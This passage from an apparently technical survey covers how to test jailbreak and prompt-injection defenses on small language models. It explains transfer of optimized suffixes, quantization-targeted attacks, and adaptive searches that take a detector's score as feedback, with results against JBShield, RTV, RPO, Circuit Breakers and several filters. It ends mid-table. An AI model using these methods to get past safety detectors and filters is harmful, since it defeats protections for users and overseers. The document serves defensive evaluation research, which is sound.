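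Wang and colleagues suspected that such models lose track of complicated prompts. To check, they had another model rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful question, from 1 to 3. The families that best resisted complex attacks had the lowest relevance scores and the largest drop in score from plain questions to attacks.

*Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) describes the same effect with ArtPrompt, an attack that hides part of the request in a picture made of text characters. Of the models in that study, TinyLlama was the most vulnerable to direct requests, yet it seemed to resist ArtPrompt strongly. It produced meaningless phrases, which the judge scored as harmless, but it rarely refused.

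According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacks that encode or disguise a request seem to work only on models capable enough to decode it. A less capable model answers harmlessly only because it can't decode the request. Once a model can, the attack works unless safety training covered that kind of disguise. A cipher attack's failure on a 1-billion-parameter model is therefore poor evidence that it would fail on a 4-billion-parameter model with the same defense.

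Testers can estimate how much the model's limited ability lowers the ASR by sorting the failed attempts into refusals and off-topic replies. Suppose an attack on 100 requests yields 10 harmful answers, 10 refusals and 80 off-topic replies. The ASR is 10%, but the model gave a harmful answer in half of the 20 cases where it clearly understood the request. The 50% isn't a fair estimate for all requests, since the 20 it understood may have been the easy ones. Still, only 10 of the 90 failures were refusals, so refusals are not the main reason the ASR is low.

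A small model's limited ability can also make its harmful answers less useful. Wang and colleagues measured how often the same sequences of words recurred in answers that the judge had scored as harmful. The repetition rate was above 0.4 for most of the weaker families and 0.8 for Dolly, compared with less than 0.05 for the two larger models. One TinyLlama model, asked how to injure people, repeated generic phrases without detail. A judge may count such text as a success, so a weak model's ASR can be too high as well as too low.

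Sometimes the defense itself leaves the model unable to answer coherently. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B with an existing defense called Circuit Breakers, and the attack success rate of their GCG suffixes fell to zero. But 77% of the model's replies to harmless, sensitive-sounding prompts were gibberish. Gibberish does not count as a refusal, so the false-refusal rate fell from 66% to 17%, which hid the problem. Testers should check for incoherent answers to harmless requests, both with and without the defense.

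### Fixed templates and optimized attacks

On capable small models, fixed templates can be far weaker than optimized attacks. On Llama-3.2-3B, the human-written templates had an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.9%, compared with 88.6% for SimpleAdaptive. On Phi-3-mini-4k, the rates were 15.7% and 87.1%. Someone who tested only with templates would conclude that these models were fairly safe before any defense was added.

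The two methods did not get the same number of tries. For each question, Wang and colleagues picked 5 of 114 templates at random and averaged the results. SimpleAdaptive also starts from a template, but then searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". The gap of about 70 points therefore reflects a better template, a search fitted to the model and many more tries. If the researchers had counted the best of all 114 templates for each question, the gap would probably have been smaller.

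Templates were often less effective than asking the question plainly. On Llama-3.2-3B, the plain question succeeded 27.1% of the time, ten percentage points more than the templates. The plain question did better on more than half of the 59 models. Developers may have trained some of these models to refuse well-known templates, while weaker models may have failed to follow the long text. In either case, a defense that stops every template on such a model has blocked an attack that was less effective than the plain question.

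Optimized attacks don't always work better than asking the question directly. On SmolLM-1.7B, SimpleAdaptive succeeded on 22.9% of the questions, while asking directly succeeded on 71.4%. AutoDAN succeeded on 86% of questions on Gemma-2-2B but only 10% on Llama-3.2-3B. PAIR was the most consistent method, with an attack success rate above 60% on most models.

When the researchers ran GCG on each model separately, its ASR ranged from 9% on MiniCPM3-4B to 74% on Qwen3-1.7B and H2O-Danube3-4B. Mia and colleagues took their GCG prompts from a public repository, and those prompts hardly ever worked. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that small models are naturally immune to GCG.

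### Attacks tuned on another model

Prompts tuned on one model transfer to others so unevenly that no typical success rate exists.

Meade and colleagues found little transfer among 13 open models. They tuned GCG suffixes on Vicuna models, alone or together with Guanaco models, and tested them on other models. On average, the suffixes worked no better than plain requests on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't even transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, in either direction. Results for prompt injection are similar. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes tuned on Qwen3-4B for single tasks worked 61% of the time on that model, 25% on Qwen3-32B and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

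Other researchers have found much more transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that GCG prompts tuned on large models also worked on most of the small models tested, but AutoDAN prompts were more specific to one model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a method that learns which known jailbreaks work on one model. The jailbreaks it chose often worked on models of other sizes and from other developers.

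A model's size and family don't reliably predict whether transferred attacks will work on it. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts tuned on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 50% of attempts against Llama-3.2-1B, 26% against Llama-3.2-3B and 41% against Llama-3.1-8B. The rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B was only 36%, even though it belongs to the same family as the source model.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, which has stronger safety training, often worked on Qwen-2.5-3B, but suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for attacks that build up a conversation. Prompts collected from easily broken models may therefore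 be a poor test of a better-protected model.

Researchers partly understand what makes a prompt transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each. A prompt that worked strongly on one model was more likely to work on another, especially if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. Wertheizer and colleagues found that similarity correlated strongly with GCG transfer within a model family (+0.91) but negatively across families (−0.34). Similarity may help in choosing among relatives of the target, but researchers still need to test the prompts on the target itself.

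An attacker can use these findings to improve transfer. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks from the retrained source worked better on the target. Ball and colleagues identified the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and found that the best suffixes push the activations away from the harmful side. They made a simple change to GCG, a standard attack, by adding this push to its objective. This raised the share of suffix and request pairs that succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B from 1.4% to 2.1%, a small gain in absolute terms.

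An attacker who has the weights can tune an attack directly on the target model instead of transferring one from another model. In the AnchorRep experiments, suffixes tuned on Mistral-7B itself worked on 77% of requests, while suffixes tuned on other models mostly worked on 23% to 47%. A low transfer rate therefore mainly measures the danger from attackers who don't download the weights.

### Quantized and distilled versions

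The model that runs on a phone often differs from the one in the research paper because developers commonly shrink models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Quantization can change the model's refusals and its ability to follow a prompt, so the control test, which runs the attacks without the defense, has to use the version that people will run.

It is hard to predict whether compression will make a model more or less robust. Wang and colleagues tested several quantized versions of the Qwen2.5 models and found them slightly more robust than the originals. The best method, AWQ, reduced the attack success rate by 15.9%. They suggest that compression removes noise that attacks exploit, but they did not test this explanation.

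Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found a change in the opposite direction. Qwen3-1.7B complied with 57% of plain unsafe requests at full precision and 78% in a 4-bit format called INT4. But the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%, and the model's score on a coding test dropped from 41% to 9%. With so many incoherent replies, it is unclear how much of the extra compliance provided useful harmful information.

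The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its compliance rate rose only from 15% to 19% with INT4. With AWQ, it fell from 15% to 11%, although AWQ had slightly raised the rate on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Such small changes could be due to chance, since the test of the larger model had only 300 requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that earlier research is divided on whether quantization after training makes models less safe, and that smaller models vary more.

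An attacker can also target the difference between a model's full-precision and quantized versions. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a suffix with which full-precision Qwen3-4B would refuse harmful requests but the INT4 version would answer them. On 426 new requests, the suffix widened the gap in harmful compliance from 8 to 14 percentage points, mostly because the full-precision model refused more often. A malicious developer can create a much larger gap by tampering with the weights. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), an altered Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate of 2.5% before quantization and up to 96% after it.

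Prompts tuned on the full-precision model and then tried on its quantized version are, strictly speaking, transferred attacks. Tuning directly on the quantized version can be awkward because its software may not support gradients. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore converted the rounded INT4 weights back to a format that supports gradients, without changing their values. They tuned the prompts on this copy and ran the final test on the real INT4 model.

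Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, can have an even greater effect. Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and measured an average ASR of 28.9% over the 12 methods. Two other models of the same size, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. An attack that works well on the first model could succeed too rarely on the other two to test a defense.

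A single extra training stage can matter as much. MiniCPM-2B comes in two versions, one of which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GCG succeeded on 50% of questions against that version and 13% against the other. The name "MiniCPM-2B" is therefore too vague, and a paper should give the exact file, its number format and any further training.

### Which attacks to keep

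The tester should first run the plain requests and every planned attack on the exact version of the model people will use, with the defense off. The results can then help the tester decide what to do with each attack.

1. **Keep** an attack if it clearly does better than plain requests and succeeds often enough for a drop to be measurable. Six successes are the bare minimum. If an attack succeeds five times without the defense and never with it, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. With six successes it is about 3%. Dozens of successes are much better, because a defense that only halves the ASR is harder to detect.
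2. **Replace** an attack if it rarely succeeds and the model mostly refuses, or if its prompts came from another model. The tester can tune the attack on the model itself, increase the budget, try other software or switch to a different method.
3. **Report it as uninformative** if it still fails after a serious attempt, or if most replies are off topic or incoherent. Its results belong in the paper, but not in an average that is supposed to show how well the defense works.

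If the undefended model answers many plain harmful requests, the main test should also include them, since they are the easiest thing for a user to try.

On Llama-3.2-3B, this rule would keep SimpleAdaptive, PAIR and GCG but replace the human-written templates. On MobiLlama-0.5B, Crescendo would be uninformative, and plain requests would be one of the most useful tests.

Some testers keep only the individual prompts that worked on the undefended model. If the model samples its answers at random, they should run those prompts again without the defense. Some will fail the second time by chance, and those failures would otherwise be attributed to the defense.

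An attack that fails on the undefended model is still worth running once on the defended model, because a success would reveal a weakness that the defense may have created. Another failure would not be evidence that the defense works.

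## Designing a test fitted to the defense

An attack that works well on the undefended model can fail against the defended one for a trivial reason, such as a filter recognizing its format. To find out whether the defense stops more than that, the tester has to fit the attack to the defense. This takes several decisions, which the tester should write down before seeing any results, because good numbers make it tempting to stop searching for attacks.

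### The attacker

The tester first describes the attacker the defense should stop. For a model inside a phone app, that might be a user who can only type prompts and read replies. For a model with published weights, it is normally someone who runs their own copy, can inspect all its internals and can query it without limit.

An attacker can have different levels of access to the model and to the defense. A company might publish a small model's weights but run a filter on its own server. An attacker could then compute gradients through the model, but could see only whether the filter blocked a prompt.

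The description should also cover what the attacker knows about the defense and what they can change. *Revisiting JBShield*, by Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar, gives a clear example for a detector that reads the activations of the model it protects. The attacker knows the model's weights, the detector's thresholds and the data used to set them, but can't alter the weights or the detector's data. They can only add text to the end of a harmful request. This restriction keeps the search manageable, but it leaves out attackers who reword the whole request or build up to it over several messages.

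### What counts as a success

An attack should count as a success only if a harmful answer reaches the attacker. If the defense includes a detector, the same prompt has to both produce a harmful answer and evade the detector. Derya and Sunar count successes this way. If the defense has several layers, a single prompt has to get past all of them.

The tester should also count searches that end without a usable prompt as failed attacks and include them in the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR). Leaving them out raises the ASR and can make one attack look better than another when both succeeded on the same number of requests.

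The judge that scores the final results should be different from the one that guided the search, because a long search can find attacks that exploit that judge's errors.

### The search

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

1. **Propose** some candidate prompts.
2. **Score** each one by how close it came to succeeding against the defended model.
3. **Select** the most promising.
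4. **Update** the candidates or the method that produces them, then start again.

Gradient methods, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search all follow this pattern. So do human attackers, who try a prompt, read the reply and then improve the prompt.

The scoring step is the main way to fit an attack to a defense, since the score can cover the defense as well as the model. Detailed feedback helps more than a yes or no. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the search becomes little better than random guessing.

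A tester with white-box access doesn't have to use gradients. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

### How many requests and how many tries

The tester has to choose how many harmful requests to include and how many tries to allow for each. More requests make the estimate more precise, while more tries make the attack stronger.

Suppose an attack fails on all $n$ requests. Its true success rate $p$ on requests of that kind could still be above zero, because the tester may have happened to pick requests on which it fails. The chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

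$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is 4.2% with 70 requests, the number Wang and colleagues used in their study of 59 small models. Getting it below 1% takes 299 requests. The 400 text requests in *HarmBench* would bring it down to about 0.7%. Five rewordings of one request don't count as five requests, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

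This bound covers only bad luck in the choice of requests. It applies to one attack at one budget and does not limit what a better attack could do.

A low success rate per try is less reassuring when someone can try repeatedly, as in the earlier example of 392 replies per request. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of getting at least one answer.

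In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect as Chouldechova and colleagues. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. Their strictest judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request, at the default randomness of a popular program for running models locally, it found at least one success for 50% of the requests. When they read the replies themselves, they put the figure at about 42%.

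The formula can't replace the measurement, because requests differ in difficulty. If one request in 100 works every time and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is again 1% per try, but it is still 1% after 100 tries. Judge errors also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 harmless replies to a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise testers to validate the whole procedure, including how it picks one reply out of many.

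### Setting the budget and deciding when to stop

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring an attack's budget in calls to the target model, because every black-box attack makes them, anyone can count them, and companies limit them by capping usage or suspending accounts. The last reason doesn't apply to a small model that the attacker has downloaded, where the limit is computing time. For such a model, a tester should report hours on a named graphics card as well as calls.

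The number of calls allowed per request can change which attack looks stronger. He and colleagues compared 11 attacks on several undefended models, including Llama-3.1-8B. At 5 calls per request on that model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of the request, on 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. A tester who had tried both for only 5 calls might have dropped Best-of-N, even though it succeeded more often at 100.

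It's therefore better to report the ASR at several budgets than at one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the ordinary ASR counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole budget. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per request by the ASR to estimate the budget needed per success. If an attack uses an average of 50 queries per request and succeeds on 10% of requests, it needs an average of $50/0.10 = 500$ queries per success.

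Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large computing budget, since they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure merely because breaking it takes some computation, if a cluster of GPUs can do it within a day. Few academic testers have that much computing power for every request, but they can report how far they took the attack.

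The tester should set a cap in advance and end the search on each request at the first success or at the cap. If the ASR is still rising when the searches reach the cap, the result reflects the cap as much as the defense, and the tester should raise the cap or report that the ASR had not leveled off. An ASR that levels off doesn't prove the defense is safe, because the search may be stuck, so the tester should then try a different kind of attack. Testing can end much sooner if the defense breaks.

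### Attacks over several rounds

The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) shows how much a single attempt can miss. It has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a stored password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read each reply before trying again. The defender started every round with no memory of the earlier ones.

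In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising at the end. In their conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

Some of that increase could come from having more tries. To check, Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and others could not. Both groups had 15 tries. Attackers with that history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. In those scenarios, at least, learning from the replies mattered far more than the number of tries.

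In another test, attackers won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round but 31% when it kept the conversation history. Tests should therefore match the conditions of the real product. If a user can open a new chat after every refusal, the simulated attacker should be able to do the same.

The models tested were large, and most of the scenarios involved prompt injection, so the percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks of small models. The method still applies, and running PAIR live against the defended model would be a simple start.

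### What human testers add

As part of their test of twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people with a cash incentive competed against one search method. The participants were also attacking defenses against prompt injection, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

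People are likely to help find jailbreaks too. A person can guess why a prompt failed and switch to a completely different idea, whereas an automated search often keeps varying the same one. Human testers also haven't been trained to refuse, while a language model playing the attacker may refuse to write some of the attacks, as Jain and colleagues mention.

A small research group can't hire 500 people, but Nasr and colleagues suggest two cheaper steps. The designers can spend some time trying to break the defense by hand, since they often know best where it is weak. They can also publish the code with a simple way to enter prompts, so that others can try to break it. For companies, Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defense works, because otherwise the testers will spend part of their time discovering that there is a filter instead of trying to get past it.

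### Counting false refusals

Every adaptive test should include a count of false refusals, measured with the same detector threshold and other settings as the ASR. Even a small rate of false refusals matters because most prompts are harmless. If one in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak and a detector wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts, then out of 100,000 prompts it would block 4,995 harmless ones and at most 100 jailbreaks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that read activations, uses a 5% limit for comparison with earlier work but adds a stricter 1% limit because that is closer to what a real product needs.

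Everyday requests for recipes or summaries are easy to recognize as harmless, so the test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a worried parent's questions about household poisons, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran a good test of the latter kind in *JBShield*, on the detector that Derya and Sunar later attacked. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. The detector still flagged harmful content in 57 of them (7%) on Llama-3-8B and 692 (81%) on Mistral-7B. The same defense can thus be tolerable on one small model and nearly unusable for such prompts on another.

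### The case of JBShield

JBShield is a useful case because its designers tried an adaptive test. The defense checks the model's activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for an attempted jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. A second component then changes the activations to push the model toward a safe answer.

Zhang and colleagues modified three known attacks to account for these signals and ran them on five models, with 50 prompts per attack and model. None of the three attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The highest attack success rate on any model was 18%, on Vicuna-7B.

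There were already reasons for caution. The paper describes the change to the attacks in only one sentence. Its text describes a test of the component that changes the activations, but the table's heading refers to the detector. The text also gives an average ASR of 0.4% for the attack based on AutoDAN, but the five figures in the table average 3.6%. With 50 prompts, the upper bound on the ASR is 5.8% even if no attack succeeds.

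Derya and Sunar revisited the defense on Llama-3-8B with 100 requests from *HarmBench*. The standard version of GCG did not get past the detector, so a tester who stopped there would have agreed with the original result. They then tried searches with different objectives, two of which took the detector's score into account.

| Aim of the search | Requests for which it produced a prompt | Reported ASR against the detector | Successes out of all 100 requests |
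|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's refusals | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Evade the detector (best version) | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Do both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Derya and Sunar computed the ASR only over requests where the search produced a prompt, which makes the combined attack look slightly better than the attack on the detector alone. Each attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests.

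Against the full defense, including the component that changes the activations, the combined attack had a reported ASR of 30.7%, or 27 of the 100 requests. The attack also worked when Derya and Sunar set up JBShield again with different amounts of reference data. Its ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector and reached 38.0% against the full defense.

The same defense on the same model had an ASR of 0% in one adaptive test and about 50% in another. Adaptive tests vary in strength, and a reader can judge one better by knowing whether the search received the detector's score, how many different approaches the testers tried, and what they did when an approach failed. The original upper bound of 5.8% did not rule out the higher ASR because it allowed for an unlucky choice of prompts but not for a weak attack.

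### RTV, the replacement

Derya and Sunar then designed a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures activations at three layers and at the last five tokens of the prompt, then compares them with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. If they resemble neither group, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had collected from their attacks on JBShield.

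That was a transferred attack, since the prompts came from a search against a different defense. They therefore designed two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV and ran each on 100 requests. The more effective attack succeeded on 7 requests. It needed an average of 514.5 iterations per request, about 13 times the 39.6 needed for the attack on JBShield.

This is much better evidence than there was for JBShield, but the ratio of 13 depends on the cap. Derya and Sunar stopped every search at 600 iterations, so the ratio could not have exceeded $600/39.6$, or about 15. The number of iterations per success shows the difference better. By the formula in *TRACE*, a success took about $39.6/0.534 = 74$ iterations against JBShield's detector and $514.5/0.07 = 7{,}350$ against RTV, roughly 100 times as many.

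This attack's success rate could still be higher than 7%. Seven successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The average search used most of its 600 iterations, so a higher cap might have produced more successes. But the successful searches averaged only 181 iterations, which suggests that the easy requests succeeded early and that more iterations might not help much with the rest.

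The detector's threshold also affects the results. Derya and Sunar set it to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, and it flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts. RTV caught all 164 older prompts at this setting, but only 133 at a stricter setting of 1%. The new attacks were tested only at 5%, and they would probably have done better at 1%.

PAIR, a well-known attack, may also be a bigger threat to RTV than the two new ones. RTV detected only 58% of 50 PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield. The prompts RTV missed did not necessarily draw harmful answers, so 42% is not an attack success rate. PAIR writes fluent requests, while both new attacks added an optimized suffix, so an obvious next test would be a fluent attack that receives RTV's score as feedback. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that RTV is weak against PAIR and that they tested only one model.

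RTV's designers reported the 7% themselves, just as JBShield's designers had reported the 0%. Designers know their defense well, but they tend to test weaknesses they have already thought of and have less reason than a rival to keep going after a good result. The thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all come with an attempt at an adaptive test. A designer's own test is still useful, especially if it reports some successful attacks, but it is weaker evidence than a failed attempt by outsiders. Outsiders need code to make such an attempt. The JBShield team's adaptive test was not public, so Derya and Sunar had to build their attack without it. Derya and Sunar promised to release their own code after peer review.

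### Objections to adaptive testing

Adaptive tests take skilled people as well as computing time, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no one can automate the part that needs skill. Testing small models takes the least computing time, since each query needs little computation, and researchers can run the whole test on their own hardware. The computing time also depends on the defense. The attack on JBShield took about 40 iterations per request, compared with the 500 that GCG normally runs. Testers need long searches only when a defense holds up, as RTV did.

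Part of the work is also becoming easier to automate. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with a fixed computing budget improved on more than 30 published attack methods, mostly by recombining them, though people still had to define what the agents should optimize. The paper argues that such automated attacks should be the minimum test for any new defense.

Researchers who can't run an adaptive test can make a narrower claim. *Beyond AUROC* does this well by stating that its attacker submits published jailbreaks without optimizing them against the detector, and that its test checks whether a detector covers known types of attack before anyone adapts to it. A low score on such a test is a good reason to reject a defense without testing it further.

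Fixed sets of prompts are necessary for comparisons and for catching regressions, which are faults that an update introduces or brings back. A developer who retrains a small model every month needs to rerun the same prompts to learn whether old jailbreaks have started working again.

Comparing defenses on a fixed set is more questionable, because it ranks them by how well they resist old prompts. Saved attacks also work much less often when the target changes. Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful contests three times against each of their three models. The prompts worked again in 67% of trials against their original target but in only 12% against the other two models.

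Testers can instead keep the procedure fixed and let the prompts vary. They use the same search method, requests and budget for every defense, but run the search afresh against each one. Luo and Han adopted five fairness rules and stated a query budget for each attack, and similar rules would suit live searches too. The search still has to receive feedback from each defense, or the comparison will favor whichever defense the method happens not to fit. Testers can then add the prompts that succeed against a defense to its regression set.

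The hardest objection to answer for small models is that anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, so prompt attacks matter less. Someone with a downloaded copy can delete a separate filter or train the refusals away. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such retraining, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that some of the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. A defense against prompts offers little protection against a determined attacker who has the weights, and designers should say so.

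According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that even capable attackers are likely to begin with quicker methods that need no training.

Prompts also spread more easily than retrained models, which help only the people who install them. Once a working prompt is posted online, anyone can paste it into any app that uses the same small model, including apps that don't give users access to the weights. An attacker can search for that prompt on a private copy, with gradients and unlimited queries, and then use it on a company's customer service chatbot. The company can't control what people do with their own copies, but it needs to know whether its defense would stop that prompt.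 A white-box adaptive test most closely simulates how the attacker would find it.

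## What happened to published defenses when attacks were fitted to them

Nasr and colleagues published the best-known test with fitted attacks in October 2025. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defenses tested. Only two of the twelve are meant to stop jailbreaks, namely RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The other ten address prompt injection, so the result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it sounds.

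### RPO and Circuit Breakers

RPO uses gradients to search for a piece of text that makes the model refuse a set of jailbreak prompts, some from earlier work and some newly generated. That text is then added to every prompt. In the first of two attacks on the defended model, Nasr and colleagues ran GCG, a method from 2023, as originally published but with RPO switched on. It succeeded on 96% of the *HarmBench* requests they used. This was only a generic optimized attack, since they did not change what GCG searches for.

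The second attack used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreak prompts, updating its weights based on how well its prompts scored. This attacker model had no safety training, and it received the methodology section of the paper that described the defense. For each request, it proposed a prompt, received the defended model's reply and a score, and revised the prompt, for five rounds per session. The score combined the *HarmBench* classifier's verdict with how likely the defended model was to produce the wanted text. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

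GCG requires the model's weights, but the learning attack needs only the replies and token scores, so it works with black-box access if the system reveals those scores.

The failure of Circuit Breakers is more surprising, because the method should help whatever the prompt looks like. It trains a model so that its internal states are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. In experiments by Wertheizer and colleagues, GCG suffixes never worked on a Llama-3-8B trained this way, although the model answered many harmless prompts with gibberish. Someone who had tested only with those suffixes would have greatly overestimated the defense, which failed on every request here.

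Both figures come from attacks that made at least 160 tries per request, in 32 sessions of five rounds each. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even plain requests can succeed with that many tries, so some of these successes might have come from repetition. Nasr and colleagues don't report the size of the protected models or the success rate of the same search without the defense. Their results refute the claim that RPO or Circuit Breakers makes a model robust, but without that baseline we can't tell how much either defense slowed the attacker down. They checked every successful attack by hand, so it is unlikely that the search merely fooled the classifier.

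Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler had already reported a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers in 2024, but with an attack that couldn't be typed as a prompt. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Schwinn and Geisler changed these numbers directly, to values that need not match any token. An attacker needs a private copy of the model to do this, and could also retrain that copy. Their result showed that the model could still produce harmful answers, but not that any prompt could elicit them. The later attack with ordinary text showed that prompts could.

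### The static-to-adaptive gap in prompt injection

The prompt injection results include the control that the jailbreak results lack. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the ten defenses on *AgentDojo*, a prompt injection benchmark built around tasks such as email and travel bookings. They compared the benchmark's own static attack, a fixed template, with an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the planted text in response to feedback, using up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the only one of the four models whose size and undefended version are both public.

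| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 39% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 25% | 100% | 54% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 31% | 94% | 29% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 35% | 99% | 58% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 33% | 82% | 51% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 1% | 61% | 31% |
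| MELON (compares two runs) | 23% | 95% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign (retrained model) | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign's self-reported attack success rate on the benchmark's static attacks was 2%, but the attack search succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios, nearly as often as against the original model.

The static result was even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini. The template never worked on it, with or without a defense, so a static test would have given every defense a perfect score. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, both with no defense and with PromptGuard.

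Three of the four filters are classifiers derived from BERT, a small language model from 2018, so they might fit on a phone. The version of PromptGuard used in the researchers' human competition has 86 million parameters, fewer than any of the 59 small models that Wang and colleagues tested. The attacker in the search saw each filter's decision and confidence score. PromptGuard lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by at most six percentage points on any of the four protected models.

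PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters. The search got past it in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 49% to 64% on the other three models. On Gemini, the median successful search took 46 queries, compared with 13 without a defense. However, the share of user tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%, so part of PIGuard's resistance might come from overblocking. Overblocking can't be the whole explanation, because the Protect AI filter reduced completed tasks to the same 39%, yet the search still got past it in 90% of scenarios.

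MELON is one of the few defenses attacked both with and without knowledge of how it works. It runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize in the second run, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of this design, by finding text that happened to take effect only in the first run. Once the attacker knew how MELON works, it looked for such text deliberately, and the success rate rose to 95%.

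The two defenses tested on other benchmarks did no better. Against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, the learning attack succeeded in every case. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and treats failure to do so as a sign of injection. The attacker got the detector to repeat the key and still switched the protected model to a different task, with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

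Nasr and colleagues left out one family of prompt injection defenses because their attack could hardly ever succeed against it. With these defenses, the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so text in an email can't add a new action. This design suits only some tasks. Jailbreak defenses have no equivalent, because the attacker is the user and the harmful request is the task itself.

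### Five defenses on small models

For models that run on a phone, the broadest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who added five lightweight defenses to the small models in their study. They applied the first four in the table, which work on the prompt, to all 59 models. They tried the fifth, R2D2, which changes the weights, on three.

| Defense | Effect on the attack success rate | Extra memory |
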